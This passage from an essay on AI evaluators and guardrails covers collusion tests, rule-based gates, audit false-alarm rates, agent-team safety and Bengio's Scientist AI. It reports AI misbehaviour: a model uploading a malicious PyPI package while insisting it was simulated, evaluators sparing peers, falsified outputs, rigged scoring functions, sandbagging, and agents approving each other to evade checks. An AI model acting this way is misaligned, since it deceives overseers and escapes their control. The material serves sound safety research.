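| Change to the evaluation | Shared error | Adopted point of view | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning but keep its actions | Little change | Less leniency | Little change, if the evaluator still recognises an ally |
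| Present the same actions as a human intruder's | Little change | Little change | Less leniency |
| Warn that a person will check every claim | Little change | Little change | Less leniency |
| Use an unrelated model | Less leniency, if it does not share the error | Perhaps little change | Less leniency, unless it is also an ally |

No single result would settle whether the evaluator was protecting the agent. A warning might make any evaluator more careful. Presenting the actions as a person's might change nothing even if the evaluator was protecting the agent, since models in the peer-preservation experiments protected human employees about as often as AI agents. A skilfully colluding evaluator might also recognise the test and behave well until it ended.

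*Sticky Collusion* used a cleaner method, keeping the model the same and changing its history. Since the colluding and wiped agents ran on the same model, a weakness built into that model cannot explain the gap between 50 and 5 acceptances. Outcomes can also reveal collusion when no one can inspect the agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that after petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing software, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. The pattern strongly suggested that the programs had learned to keep prices high, though nobody had to show that they intended to.

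The online shop could run a small version of these tests. Suppose its checker passes 12 of 100 bad refund drafts. If it passes the same 12 when the shop presents them as a new employee's work, the checker and the drafter probably misread the policy in the same way. If it passes only two of them, the other ten verdicts depended on whose work the checker thought it was judging, which would be favoritism. To show collusion, the shop would also need evidence that the drafter was responding to the checker, for instance by sending worse drafts whenever it knew this checker would review them.

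Sol's job was only to analyze and report, so barring it from acting would not have made its accounts any stricter, but a bar can still protect the evidence. The researchers found the falsified outputs, which the first sweep had missed, because they could go back to the same transcripts. If analysis agents had been able to edit those transcripts, one mistaken or dishonest agent might have made the second review worthless.

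## Pipelines in which the evaluator cannot act

In the METR investigation, people read the evaluator's reports and decided what to do about them. Three designs from 2026 send the verdict to other software and give the evaluator no other power. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, use a website's sign-up records to judge an agent that edits the site. Jing puts a gate of fixed rules between an agent and the computer it controls. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, checks coding agents with a monitor that contains no language model. All three rely on the surrounding software to limit the evaluator, rather than on a model designed never to act, like the proposed Scientist AI. Designs this explicit are rare, since Shi and DiFranzo found a clearly separate validator in only four of 63 documents.

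| | Park and Choi | Jing | Khurana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | An agent that edits a website | A planner that drafts commands | Agents that write data-processing code |
| Who judges | A separate program that reads sign-up counts | A gate with 17 fixed rules | A monitor with fixed limits |
| Who executes | Software that publishes a change or undoes it | An executor with special privileges | The coding agents, under a planning agent |
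| Who can change the permissions | The people running the test | The operator, but not the agent | The people who configure the system |
| Measured cost | None measured | 11.1% of harmless tasks refused | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task |

### Counting sign-ups instead of reading about them

Park and Choi's design grew out of a consumer web service whose agents planned work, did it and judged their own progress. Over six weeks the agents accepted all 57 rounds they evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and every other outside measure stayed flat or at zero.

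To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers had an agent edit a small website to attract more sign-ups. Simulated users visited each version, and a program calculated the number of sign-ups based on four features of the site, such as page size. The agent did not know which features counted, and it could not reach the program because the researchers ran the two on separate networks. Before each run, they had the agent try to fetch a secret string from the program's network and went ahead only if it failed.

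In each round the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Other software published accepted changes. If a change was rejected, the software restored the last accepted version and gave the agent the reason. The researchers compared three evaluators, each in three runs of six rounds. The site began with about 33 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | What it could see | Bad changes accepted | Improvements rejected | Average sign-ups at the end |
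|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own account | 100% | 0% | 77 |
| A stronger model | The agent's summary, the files and the exact changes | 40% | 37.5% | 87 |
| The counting program | The number of sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 113 |

The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, but 30 of them did not raise sign-ups. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and its next three, including a customer's testimonial, lowered them to 91. The agent judged its own work and accepted all six changes.

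The counting program has a perfect record because it accepted a change only if the count rose. A more informative result comes from a control task, where success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as including an email field. The stronger model accepted no bad changes on that task, so its errors on the sign-up task seem to come more from missing evidence than from leniency. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were so few runs and only one model did the work.

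Judging changes by a count can also favor the wrong ones. In one round, the stronger model rejected the removal of a step that verified users' email addresses, reasoning that this would let in unverified sign-ups. The sign-up count rose by 7, so the counting program would have accepted the removal. The same rule would reject any maintenance work that left sign-ups unchanged. On a real site, where sign-ups vary from day to day, it would also reject some improvements by chance.

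### When the evaluator reads the worker's reasoning

An evaluator that sees the worker's account alongside the facts may give the account too much weight. Anthropic found this when it examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

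Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026), the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when given only the tool calls and their results.

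One would expect this result if a monitor adopts the worker's point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did. Similarly, when Anthropic gave copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the incident without the rest of the conversation, they recognised that the system was real much more often than the original model had. But a monitor that flags more actions is not necessarily more accurate, and the two percentages do not measure how many harmless actions it would flag if it did not see the reasoning. The monitors that read the reasoning did catch the other incidents Anthropic tested them on.

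The shop's checker should therefore look up the courier's delivery record instead of reading the drafter's summary of it. If the drafter's reasoning is worth reading, the checker can read it after giving a verdict based on the records.

### A gate between the agent and the computer

Jing's design divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, such as deleting a file. A gate compares the draft with its rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor carries out what the gate allows, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. "Ask" sends the decision to a person, and if nobody answers in time, the action does not go ahead. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log, so it cannot loosen its own limits.

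In an early version, the agent could change a file after the gate had approved it but before the executor ran it. In the shop example, the drafter could likewise raise a refund from $60 to $600 after the checker had passed it. In a test of seven altered files, two deleted a decoy that Jing had placed. Jing then tied each approval to the exact contents of the file, and none of the seven ran. A later version also made each approval valid only once.

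Jing tested 117 disguised attempts at forbidden actions. Without any protection, 98.3% succeeded. A simple text-matching gate cut this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles cut it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, which limits where a program can write and delete, cut it to 7.7%. Much of the protection therefore came from the sandbox, which does not judge what an action is for. The 7.7% figure comes from a simulated sandbox. With the real one, 5 of 66 attempts (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted.

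The system also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks, the 11.1% in the table. The gate had approved all six. It allowed agents to write in a temporary folder outside the sandbox's limits, so the sandbox stopped work that the gate had approved. Matching the two sets of limits might prevent most of these refusals. Claude Opus 5, given only an instruction to demand approval, failed to carry out 1 of 30 harmless tasks, but it let 53 of 59 disguised attempts through. Those cases were a different sample, so the comparison is rough.

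The log also needed testing, because it silently lost about 10% of the records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31% when eight did. An auditor reading that log would have unknowingly judged an incomplete history. Making the processes take turns ended the losses, but writes then took about 4.5 times as long.

### When agents approve one another

Jing counts every "ask" as a yes, pessimistically assuming that the agent that wants the action also answers the question. Companies can create this situation by accident. According to an industry analysis Jing cites, separating duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, whereas agents can do so "by routing through each other".

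Suppose the shop requires two agents to sign any refund over $500. If the drafter can start new agents, it can start one, describe the refund favorably and ask it to sign. The log then shows two signatures, but the drafter chose the second signer and what it would know. Two permanent agents can also defeat the rule. If the checker signs the drafter's refunds and the drafter signs the checker's requests for wider permissions, they can trade approvals, as in Tirole's model of a supervisor and an agent who exchange favors.

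A second agent's approval is useful only if the requesting agent can't choose the approver, create it or do it a favor in return. The organization running the agents can arrange this by allowing approvals in only one direction and recording who started each agent. Fixed rules also help because favors and persuasion can't change them. But when a rule returns "ask", someone still has to decide, and Jing warns that people can be persuaded. Jing did not test collusion among several agents.

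### A monitor made of fixed rules

Khurana's system writes and runs programs that process data. A planning agent called the Architect divides the job into steps and creates coding agents to carry them out. After each coding agent runs, the Monitor checks the result against a list of limits.

| What the Monitor measures | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of data lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows of data gained | 500% | None |
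| Rise in the share of empty values | 20 percentage points | None |
| Time one agent has taken | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Share of the budget spent | 80% | 100% |

The Monitor then returns a verdict to continue, warn, pause, abort or retry. It does not write or repair code.

In one task, the system had to average a measure of magnetic activity across three files of hourly readings. The files had no column headings, so the coding agent's program read the first line of data as headings and matched up the wrong columns. The program produced a valid-looking table that was 260 times too long, with no error message. The Monitor noticed the extra rows during a trial on 100 rows. The Architect replanned the step, and the next attempt worked. Under Khurana's limits, extra rows and empty values trigger only warnings. A warning was enough here because the Architect could act on it.

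Rules this simple are fast and give the same answer every time, but they measure only symptoms. A correct program that averages a year of hourly readings into one number loses more than 99% of its rows, and the limit on lost rows can't by itself distinguish this from a faulty filter. A program that adds up the wrong column may lose no rows and so stay within the limit.

Khurana did not run the system with the Monitor switched off, so its effect on the results is unknown. Khurana also tested removing a different kind of review, in which a language model criticises the plan before any code runs. Without it, the success rate on 100 simple database tasks rose from 61% to 68%, and the average time fell from 357 seconds to 133. Three repeat runs of the full system completed 60, 60 and 64 tasks, so the improvement is probably more than chance. The critic had raised unlikely problems, and the rewrites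 that followed introduced errors. Khurana still expects such criticism to help on more complicated work.

### Does blocking count as acting?

The fourth premise of the argument for permanently barring evaluators from acting is that someone else can act on the verdict in time. The obvious candidate is a gate, a program that blocks an action when the evaluator rejects it. But for a customer whose refund stays blocked, the effect is the same as if the evaluator had blocked it directly. By the accountants' standard, even the power to block would count as management work.

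I think blocking is a form of acting, but it is narrow enough that a rule against evaluators acting can safely allow it. Someone else decides in advance what a pass or a fail does, and the evaluator only chooses between them. It can hold a $76 refund but can't change it to $68. Blocking also creates no new work for the evaluator to judge later, so it doesn't end up reviewing its own work. A biased evaluator can still do harm by passing or failing the wrong refunds.

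Blocking is safest before an action starts. Suppose the shop is moving store credit between two accounts, and a gate halts the process after the credit has left the first account but before it reaches the second. The customer is then worse off than if the gate had done nothing. Park and Choi's pipeline can avoid this problem because a website has earlier versions to return to.

| | The evaluator only reports | Its verdict moves a gate | It intervenes itself |
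|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on when someone reads the report | Immediate, if the action waits for a verdict | Immediate, even for problems nobody planned for |
| Cost of a false alarm | A reader's time | Delayed or lost work | Altered work, which may be hard to restore |
| Accountability | The reader makes the decision and answers for it | The operator answers for what a fail does | The evaluator both decides and acts, so nobody else has checked the result |

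Even an accurate report can arrive too late to stop an attack. One of the incidents Anthropic examined took place in January 2026, but the company did not find the transcript until August. By contrast, Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. Speed may not explain the whole difference, because the new monitors may also differ in other ways from the one that missed the PyPI upload.

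An evaluator that can intervene has an advantage when stopping the agent is not enough. If an agent has leaked a password, blocking its next message doesn't undo the leak, and someone has to cancel the password. The operator can prepare for this by writing a small program that cancels the agent's passwords whenever the evaluator returns a certain verdict. The evaluator then triggers a response that a person designed, but can't choose a different one. In emergencies that nobody foresaw, the fourth premise holds only if a person with the right powers is on call.

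The operator must also decide what happens when no verdict arrives. In 32 tests, Jing deliberately broke part of the system, for example by corrupting the file of rules. The system still blocked the action in 87.5% of the tests, but in the rest it failed open even though it was designed to fail closed.

### How false alarms add up

How well a gate works depends on how accurate the evaluator's verdicts are. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models as auditors on logs of agents at work. The logs came from METR, whose human reviewers had already marked which ones contained misbehavior. Some agents had cheated on their tasks, and others had sandbagged, meaning they hid their true ability. In one case of cheating, an agent altered the function that scored its work so that it always received a pass, and every auditor caught this.

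At a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of innocent logs were wrongly flagged, the best auditors caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial. METR had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its recorded reasoning. An agent that hid its ability without such instructions might leave different traces.

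Whether an auditor that catches 80% of sandbagging is good enough to serve as an automatic gate depends on how common sandbagging is. Suppose a company audits 10,000 runs, and 100 of them (1%) are sandbagged. The auditor catches 80 of those and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 good runs, which is 495 false alarms. Only about 14% of the 575 flagged runs are sandbagged.

| Share of the 10,000 runs that are bad | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
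|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

If every flag blocked a run automatically, the company in the 1% example would stop about six good runs for each bad one. That is worthwhile only if a bad run does more than six times as much harm as blocking a good one. A gate that checked every step would stop good runs even more often. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors were independent, a good run of 20 steps would have a 64% chance of stopping at least once.

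A second auditor helps less when its errors are correlated with the first's. If the company blocked a run only when two auditors with these error rates both flagged it, and their errors were independent, it would block 64 bad runs and about 25 good ones, so 72% of the blocked runs would be bad. If the auditors' verdicts instead had a correlation of 0.5 within the good runs and within the bad ones, it would block 72 bad runs and about 260 good ones, so only 22% of the blocked runs would be bad.

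The same flags are much more useful to a person. At ten minutes each, reading all 10,000 runs would take about 1,670 hours, but reading the 575 flagged runs would take 96 hours. In another experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditor working alone exposed only one of three saboteur models. A human auditor who read some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behavior supplied the evidence that exposed the other two.

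When a single payment is flagged, it is usually sensible to hold it until someone has looked, since delaying a refund by a day does less harm than cancelling it, which may lose the shop a customer. This works only while there are enough people to look. After the incidents, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and a first scan for signs of internet access left 9.2 million for Claude to review. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 5% of that many transcripts would produce about 460,000 false alarms.

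Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where a company must catch nearly every case of misbehavior, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The arithmetic supports this, but when misbehavior is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate by more than a factor of two. If an auditor catches 80% of bad runs and flags 5% of good ones, 575 flags in 10,000 runs imply that 1% of runs are bad. If it actually flags 4% of good runs, the same 575 flags imply that 2.3% are bad.

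Some models also refuse to evaluate, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did when Hall and Thompson asked them to review the logs using METR's original instructions. A refusal leaves an auditor's report blank, but it could halt a pipeline that needs the evaluator's approval to continue.

### When everyone leaves it to the checker

Appointing a dedicated checker may lead the other agents to stop checking. A drafter whose instructions mention a checker might leave doubtful cases for it to resolve, and a pipeline of three agents could end up with only one that is careful. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because someone else might deal with it.

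Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in teams of AI agents. In one task, agents built a program that reads hospital records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The data made doing both impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a manager and eight coders on the same model, with each coder writing one part.

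The teams' programs missed more patients. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with a team than with a single agent. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most 5 points for two less capable models.

A model then read the transcripts to see what the agents had done. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviors shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. This fits diffusion of responsibility, but the researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so something else may have caused both the neglect and the missed patients.

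Adding reviewers did not reliably help. In one arrangement, each coder had its own reviewer and could not finish its part until that reviewer approved it. In others, the coders reviewed one another or the manager reviewed them all. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not close the gap, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to ensure that the finished program met the safety goal, and it could change any coder's files. This raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, though not for every model. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team, the gain was 32 points, and only this combination worked reliably across models.

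One likely reason is that reviewers approve individual parts, and each part can look sound while the whole program misses patients. But some reviewers had instructions to test the whole system, so this can't be the full explanation. The lead was also clearly responsible for the result and had the power to fix what it found.

That last difference counts against barring evaluators from acting, because the most successful checker in the study was also a worker. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead that could only pass or fail the finished program, so they can't say whether the improvement came from ownership or from editing. In another task, where teams wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the other agents improved the ethical quality of the work by one older model, Opus 4.1. A different agent wrote up the proposal, so this lead seems to have worked mainly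 by instructing others rather than editing.

The safety lead helped less in a task about recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. By itself, it raised the safety score by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Combined with the specification, it recovered about 8.5 of the 12 points that teams had lost.

These experiments do not settle whether appointing a checker makes other agents careless. The researchers recorded only whether any agent on a team had tested the program, so the figures could have stayed the same even if seven coders stopped testing when the eighth became lead. The coders also neglected the program as a whole when nobody was assigned to check it, which suggests that removing the checker would not make them careful again. The shop could test the objection by giving its drafter the same complaints twice, once with instructions that mention a checker and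 once without, and comparing the errors in the first drafts.

The shop can also have a safety lead without giving its checker any tools. One of the working agents could be responsible for the whole refund process, test it from complaint to payment and fix any problems it finds. The checker would judge those fixes as it judges any other agent's work.

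## Scientist AI, a monitor designed never to act

In the pipelines above, the surrounding software keeps the evaluator from acting, but the model could run a tool if someone gave it one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the limit into the model itself. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would be trained to have no goals to act on. It would estimate what another agent's action would lead to, and other software would block the action if harm looked too likely.

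Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports CAN$300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany.

### Explaining first, answering second

The 2025 design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories about what caused a set of observations. It gives more weight to theories that fit the observations and are short to state. Given a question and a possible answer, the inference machine returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories according to their weights. Nobody could list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average.

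An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person would. Scientist AI would learn from data that separates what people write from what is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this step contextualization. For example, the data would record as a fact that a customer wrote "the kettle arrived cracked", but the model would have to estimate whether the kettle was cracked.

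If this works, it would help with a weakness that permissions don't address. In METR's investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted an attacker's claim to have the board's approval. In contextualized data, that claim would be an observation to explain, and a good explanation would be that an attacker wanted to look authorized.

To use Scientist AI as a guardrail, an operator would have the world model generate plausible readings of a safety rule. The inference machine would then estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks the rule under at least one reading. Software would reject the action if that estimate exceeded a threshold.

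### Choosing a threshold for the kettle

Suppose the guardrail must decide whether the shop's sending agent may refund $60 for the cracked kettle. Harm here means paying a refund the shop doesn't owe. The world model has three theories. The courier's delivery photo shows an undamaged box.

| Theory | Weight before the photo | Chance of such a photo if the theory is true | Product | Weight after the photo |
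|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle broke in transit | 90% | 30% | 0.270 | 75% |
| The customer dropped it | 7% | 90% | 0.063 | 17.5% |
| The customer's picture shows another kettle | 3% | 90% | 0.027 | 7.5% |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.36, gives the new weights. The shop owes the refund only if the kettle broke in transit, so the photo raises the chance of harm from 10% to 25%. A 20% threshold would block the payment, and a 30% threshold would allow it.

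To compare the choices, suppose the guardrail checks 1,000 refunds and its probabilities are accurate. It assigns 800 of them a 1% chance of being wrong, 150 a 10% chance, 40 a 25% chance and 10 an 80% chance. On average, 41 will be wrong.

| Block at or above | Wrong refunds blocked | Wrong refunds paid | Correct refunds blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 33 | 2 |
| 20% | 18 | 23 | 32 |
| 5% | 33 | 8 | 167 |
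| 0.5% | 41 | 0 | 959 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong refund costs the shop $60 and blocking a correct one costs $5 in staff time, blocking is cheaper on average whenever 60 × p is more than 5 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. This holds for any p above about 7.7%. An action that could kill people would need a far lower threshold, and the guardrail would then stop much more harmless work. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, because it leaves fewer cases where the guardrail is unsure whether a refund is correct.

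### How small risks add up

Before proposing Scientist AI, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested guardrails of this kind in a simple game in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). An agent chose one of ten actions on each turn, for up to 25 turns. Each action gave a random reward, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent had to learn from the rewards which actions gave the most.

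One guardrail averaged over the theories, as in the kettle example. Another used the most pessimistic theory that was still plausible. If the dropped-kettle theory counted as plausible, this guardrail would put the chance of harm at 100%.

Over 10,000 games, the pessimistic guardrail allowed few explosions when it counted many theories as plausible, but it rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. When it counted few theories as plausible, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent.

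Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a 10% threshold. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The 2026 paper therefore sets one threshold for each decision and another for the whole deployment. It measures how much a decision raises the log-odds of harm compared with withholding the output. If p is the probability of harm, the log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Raising the probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Suppose the threshold for each decision is 0.1, and 50 decisions each add just under that. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by almost 5, which takes a 1% chance of harm to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues say a designer must show how the threshold for each decision keeps the total acceptable, but they leave the method to future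 work.

The rule also assumes that blocking an action is the safe choice. If an agent proposes freezing an account that a thief is emptying, blocking the freeze lets the thief keep taking money.

### Why it should have no goals

The 2025 proposal describes agency as intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but output only probabilities and have no goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that models acquire goals when they are trained on rewards for results or trained to imitate people, who have goals of their own. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that critics spared failing agents, and *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain this. If so, a model that explained people without imitating them might grade a failing agent more honestly, though nobody has tested this.

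Scientist AI's training would instead fit the model to a fixed set of data. In the 2026 version, no step of training may favor one model over another because of what happens when people use its predictions. Developers couldn't run two models in the shop for a month and keep the one whose predictions came true more often, because this could favor a model that makes the world easier to predict. They could only record what happened and add it to the data for a later model. A company would find this rule hard to keep, since its customers care about the results they get when they use the model.

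The argument also requires each question to have exactly one right answer. Otherwise, the model could choose among right answers by their effects. A question that assumes something impossible breaks this condition because any probability would fit, so the guardrail has to reject such questions. The model must keep no memory between questions, which makes a plan that spans several questions harder to carry out. The world model must also favor short theories. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions would divide the weight by 1,024.

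Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and the most that training can multiply such a share. Nobody can calculate either number for a real system, but if the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

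They expect the share to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 risky replies each, so the guardrail has to approve 10,000 replies it should have blocked. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The proof does not assume that errors are independent, and they probably wouldn't be. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes without coordinating, and a single error about flattery could lead a guardrail to approve thousands of harmful replies. The share of dangerous predictors could therefore be much larger than the example suggests. The proof also leaves out harm from isolated honest mistakes, the kind of harm the shop would see most often.

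### Predictions that make themselves true

A guardrail that never uses tools still affects which customers get their money. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that any system that answers questions influences the world through the people who act on its answers. The problem is greatest when publishing a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

In a simple example from the 2026 paper, a counter goes up or down by one at each step. Its chance of going up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct once published, so a predictor with a preference for high numbers could announce 75% every time without being wrong.

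Bengio and colleagues answered in 2025 that users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. This removes the predictor's influence on the event, but the answer may be wrong once people see it. They also suggested having a second copy of the predictor judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates the effect of publishing each forecast. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses among them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm.

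The training rule also gives some protection. In the counter example, a predictor that fully met the rule could not steer the counter toward 10 from both sides, because any pull toward 10 would need an equal pull toward −10. But the predictor could still hold the counter near zero.

These replies address the predictor's motive for using its influence, but they don't remove the influence. When the guardrail blocks a refund, the shop may never find out whether the kettle arrived cracked. A guardrail that overestimates risk would therefore produce little evidence of its mistakes unless a person investigates a random sample of the refunds it blocks.

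### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor can build an agent around it. A short program can query the predictor for what someone would do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next query and repeat. The 2025 proposal describes this and warns that a user might do it by accident.

During the Christmas rush, the shop could inadvertently start using the predictor to set refunds. Its software might query the predictor for the probability that each possible refund, from $1 to $76, is wrong, then pay the amount with the lowest risk. The predictor would still return only probabilities, but the system would now both set and approve refunds. If the predictor misread the policy and rated $68 as the safest amount, the software would pay $68.

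Bengio and colleagues reply that another copy of Scientist AI could check each question and answer for danger, and that laws and security measures must address the remaining risk. But a second copy may share the first one's misreading, and whoever builds the agent can leave it out. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor inside an agent.

LawZero plans to combine the predictor with other components. It describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. Any ability to act would be in separate software that people can inspect, and the predictor would check what that software does. This keeps the predictor free of goals, but whether the whole system can act depends on the separate software.

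The argument for a permanent bar assumed, among other things, that someone will lift any bar that can be lifted. Scientist AI's bar on acting comes from its training, which can't be undone by changing a setting, so it is harder to remove than a permission. But an operator under pressure can write a program around the model that acts on its outputs, which may take an afternoon.

### Can it keep up with the agents it judges?

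The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because otherwise the agent may find a way around it. Suppose the agent can resubmit rejected actions, and the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful version in 1,000. If the guardrail's errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list agents learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate as an open problem.

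Bengio and colleagues argue that giving up goals need not make a model less capable. Contextualizing a text adds information about who wrote it without removing any, so in principle one could recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions from Scientist AI's probabilities. They expect this to work with the same data, computing power and kinds of network, but have not tested it in an experiment.

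Even if they are right, matching next-word prediction may not be enough. Companies train agents further by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may lead an agent to discover tricks that no text describes. A predictor could learn about them only after someone had recorded them.

A weaker guardrail could still be useful alongside other checks. In an example where an agent proposes deploying a software patch, *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, used with independent verification and operational controls. A failed test can block the patch even if the predictor did not flag a problem.

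### What exists so far

None of these papers describes a trained Scientist AI judging a real agent. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In November, Be Giant described the system as still being built.

| Part of the proposal | What researchers have done | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking actions above a threshold | Tested it in the game with ten actions | That it works on real agents |
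| Contextualization | Set out the requirements | A complete method, and a model that learns the difference between claims and facts |
| Training that ignores consequences | Defined it, and proved that an ideal predictor has the required symmetry | A practical training process that meets the definition |
| Rarity of dangerous predictors | Proved the upper limit | That the two numbers in it are small |
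| Capability | Argued that the model loses no information | A comparison with ordinary models |

LawZero also reports experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Its researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training and behave differently afterwards. This is a reason to care how developers train a guardrail, but the experiments did not test Scientist AI.

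The 2025 proposal also included a version that would be quicker and easier to build, in which developers would fine-tune an existing language model to give short explanations and estimate risks. But that model would already have learned to imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

The 2026 paper suggests training an ordinary language model further on contextualized data with the new objective, then comparing its safety and accuracy with those of the original. Researchers could also train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but a search that found none would not prove it, because it might have missed some.
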